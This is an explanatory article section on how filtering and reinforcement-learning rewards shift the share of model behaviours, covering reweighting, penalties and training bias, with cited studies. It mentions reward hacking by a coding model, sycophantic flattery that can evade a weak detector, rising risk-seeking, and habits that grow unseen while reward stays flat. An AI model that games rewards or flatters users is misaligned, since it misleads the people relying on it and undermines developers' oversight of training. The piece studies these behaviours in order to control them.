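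After each update, Soubki and colleagues estimated the change in hint-following from a covariance and compared the total with direct measurements on separate samples. The final averages differed by less than 0.033. They repeated this with 15 features of the internal activity of a 2-billion-parameter model, and the estimated changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.98.

The close match is less surprising given that the covariance already includes the effect of training. Soubki and colleagues weight each answer by its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one, so the covariance corresponds to Δp, not to the S that a developer can calculate before retraining. They describe this as accounting and not a forecast. The experiment does show that modest samples are enough to follow a trait through training. The starting point also had some predictive value,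 since features that correlated positively with reward before training generally rose, and those that correlated negatively generally fell.

Measurements taken before training can't be used to forecast the rise of a habit that the model doesn't yet show. In one run from *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), an answer format that the final evaluation rejects appeared in none of the first 400 attempts and 391 of the last 400. Because the format was absent at the start, its spread across attempts was zero, so the forecast change was also zero. The judge's average reward did not rise over the run, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the change.

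OpenAI's goblin investigation is probably the closest to the whole procedure on a deployed system, since it covered both the reward and the rate of goblin mentions during training. But OpenAI reported the direction of selection and not its size, and didn't describe a control that would separate retention from training bias.

### Holding or steering a share

Suppose the assistant's developer wants to keep test-running at 20% because more test runs would cost too much. Weighting each accepted trace by 1/a, where a is the acceptance rate for its kind, brings S to zero. The 120 accepted traces with a test run then count as 120/0.60 = 200, and the 320 without one count as 320/0.40 = 800, which restores the original 20%. Discarding a random third of the 120 traces with a test run also restores it. The filter can still select for other qualities among the traces of each kind.

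The acceptance rates have to be accurate for each task type, and none can be zero. *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026) sets the same condition for a similar kind of weighting.

Even perfect weights control only S. If b is −5 points, the share of traces with test runs will fall from 20% to 15% even if S is zero. If h is one half, keeping the share at 20% requires an S of 10 points, as in the earlier example. Traces with test runs must then make up 30% of the weighted training data, so each accepted trace with a test run should count 1.14 times as much as one without. This works only as long as the estimates of h and b remain accurate.

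*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proposes dividing an outcome's reward by its current share instead of by its acceptance rate. This is meant to preserve variety, not to hold a share where it is. In the paper's idealized model, shares settle in proportion to reward, so with acceptance rates of 60% and 40%, test-running would settle at 60% instead of approaching 100%. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good destinations, the method found all of them, while ordinary GRPO concentrated on one. Very rare outcomes would get enormous weights, so the method limits them. Training bias would also shift where the shares settle.

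In reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an unwanted behavior appears. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above the base model's level, and Soubki and colleagues suggest a similar one for unwanted traits. A penalty depends on a reliable detector. If the detector recognizes only blatant flattery, subtle flattery keeps its advantage and can become more common.

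The July 2026 project tried two other interventions, each in a single run. In one run, the candidates had become so alike that the trait had stopped changing. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the judge's preferences began to move the trait again. The added answers supply the variation that selection needs, but the judge still determines the direction. They also act as reference data and pull the trait's share toward its share in the base model.

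In the other run, risk-seeking had climbed almost to the top of the scale. Replacing the base-model judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answers, which set agreement to −1, reversed the trend. Such a reversal requires some cautious answers among the candidates, so a developer who waits until the spread is gone will have to restore it first.

OpenAI filtered its training data and removed the reward that favored goblins, which ended that source of selection. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI also added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, telling the model to avoid goblins. This instruction changes what users see but not the model's weights, so the habit may return under another prompt.

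There is also a limit to how much training bias a filter can offset. At most, a filter can remove every trace that shows a behavior, which makes S equal to −p. If the behavior has a share of 5%, h is one half and b is +3 points, the share still rises by half a point with the best possible filter. The coding model that hacked more after training on hack-free answers was an example. In such cases, the developer has to reduce the bias itself, for example by keeping the same prompt in generation and training, changing the reference data or starting from different weights.
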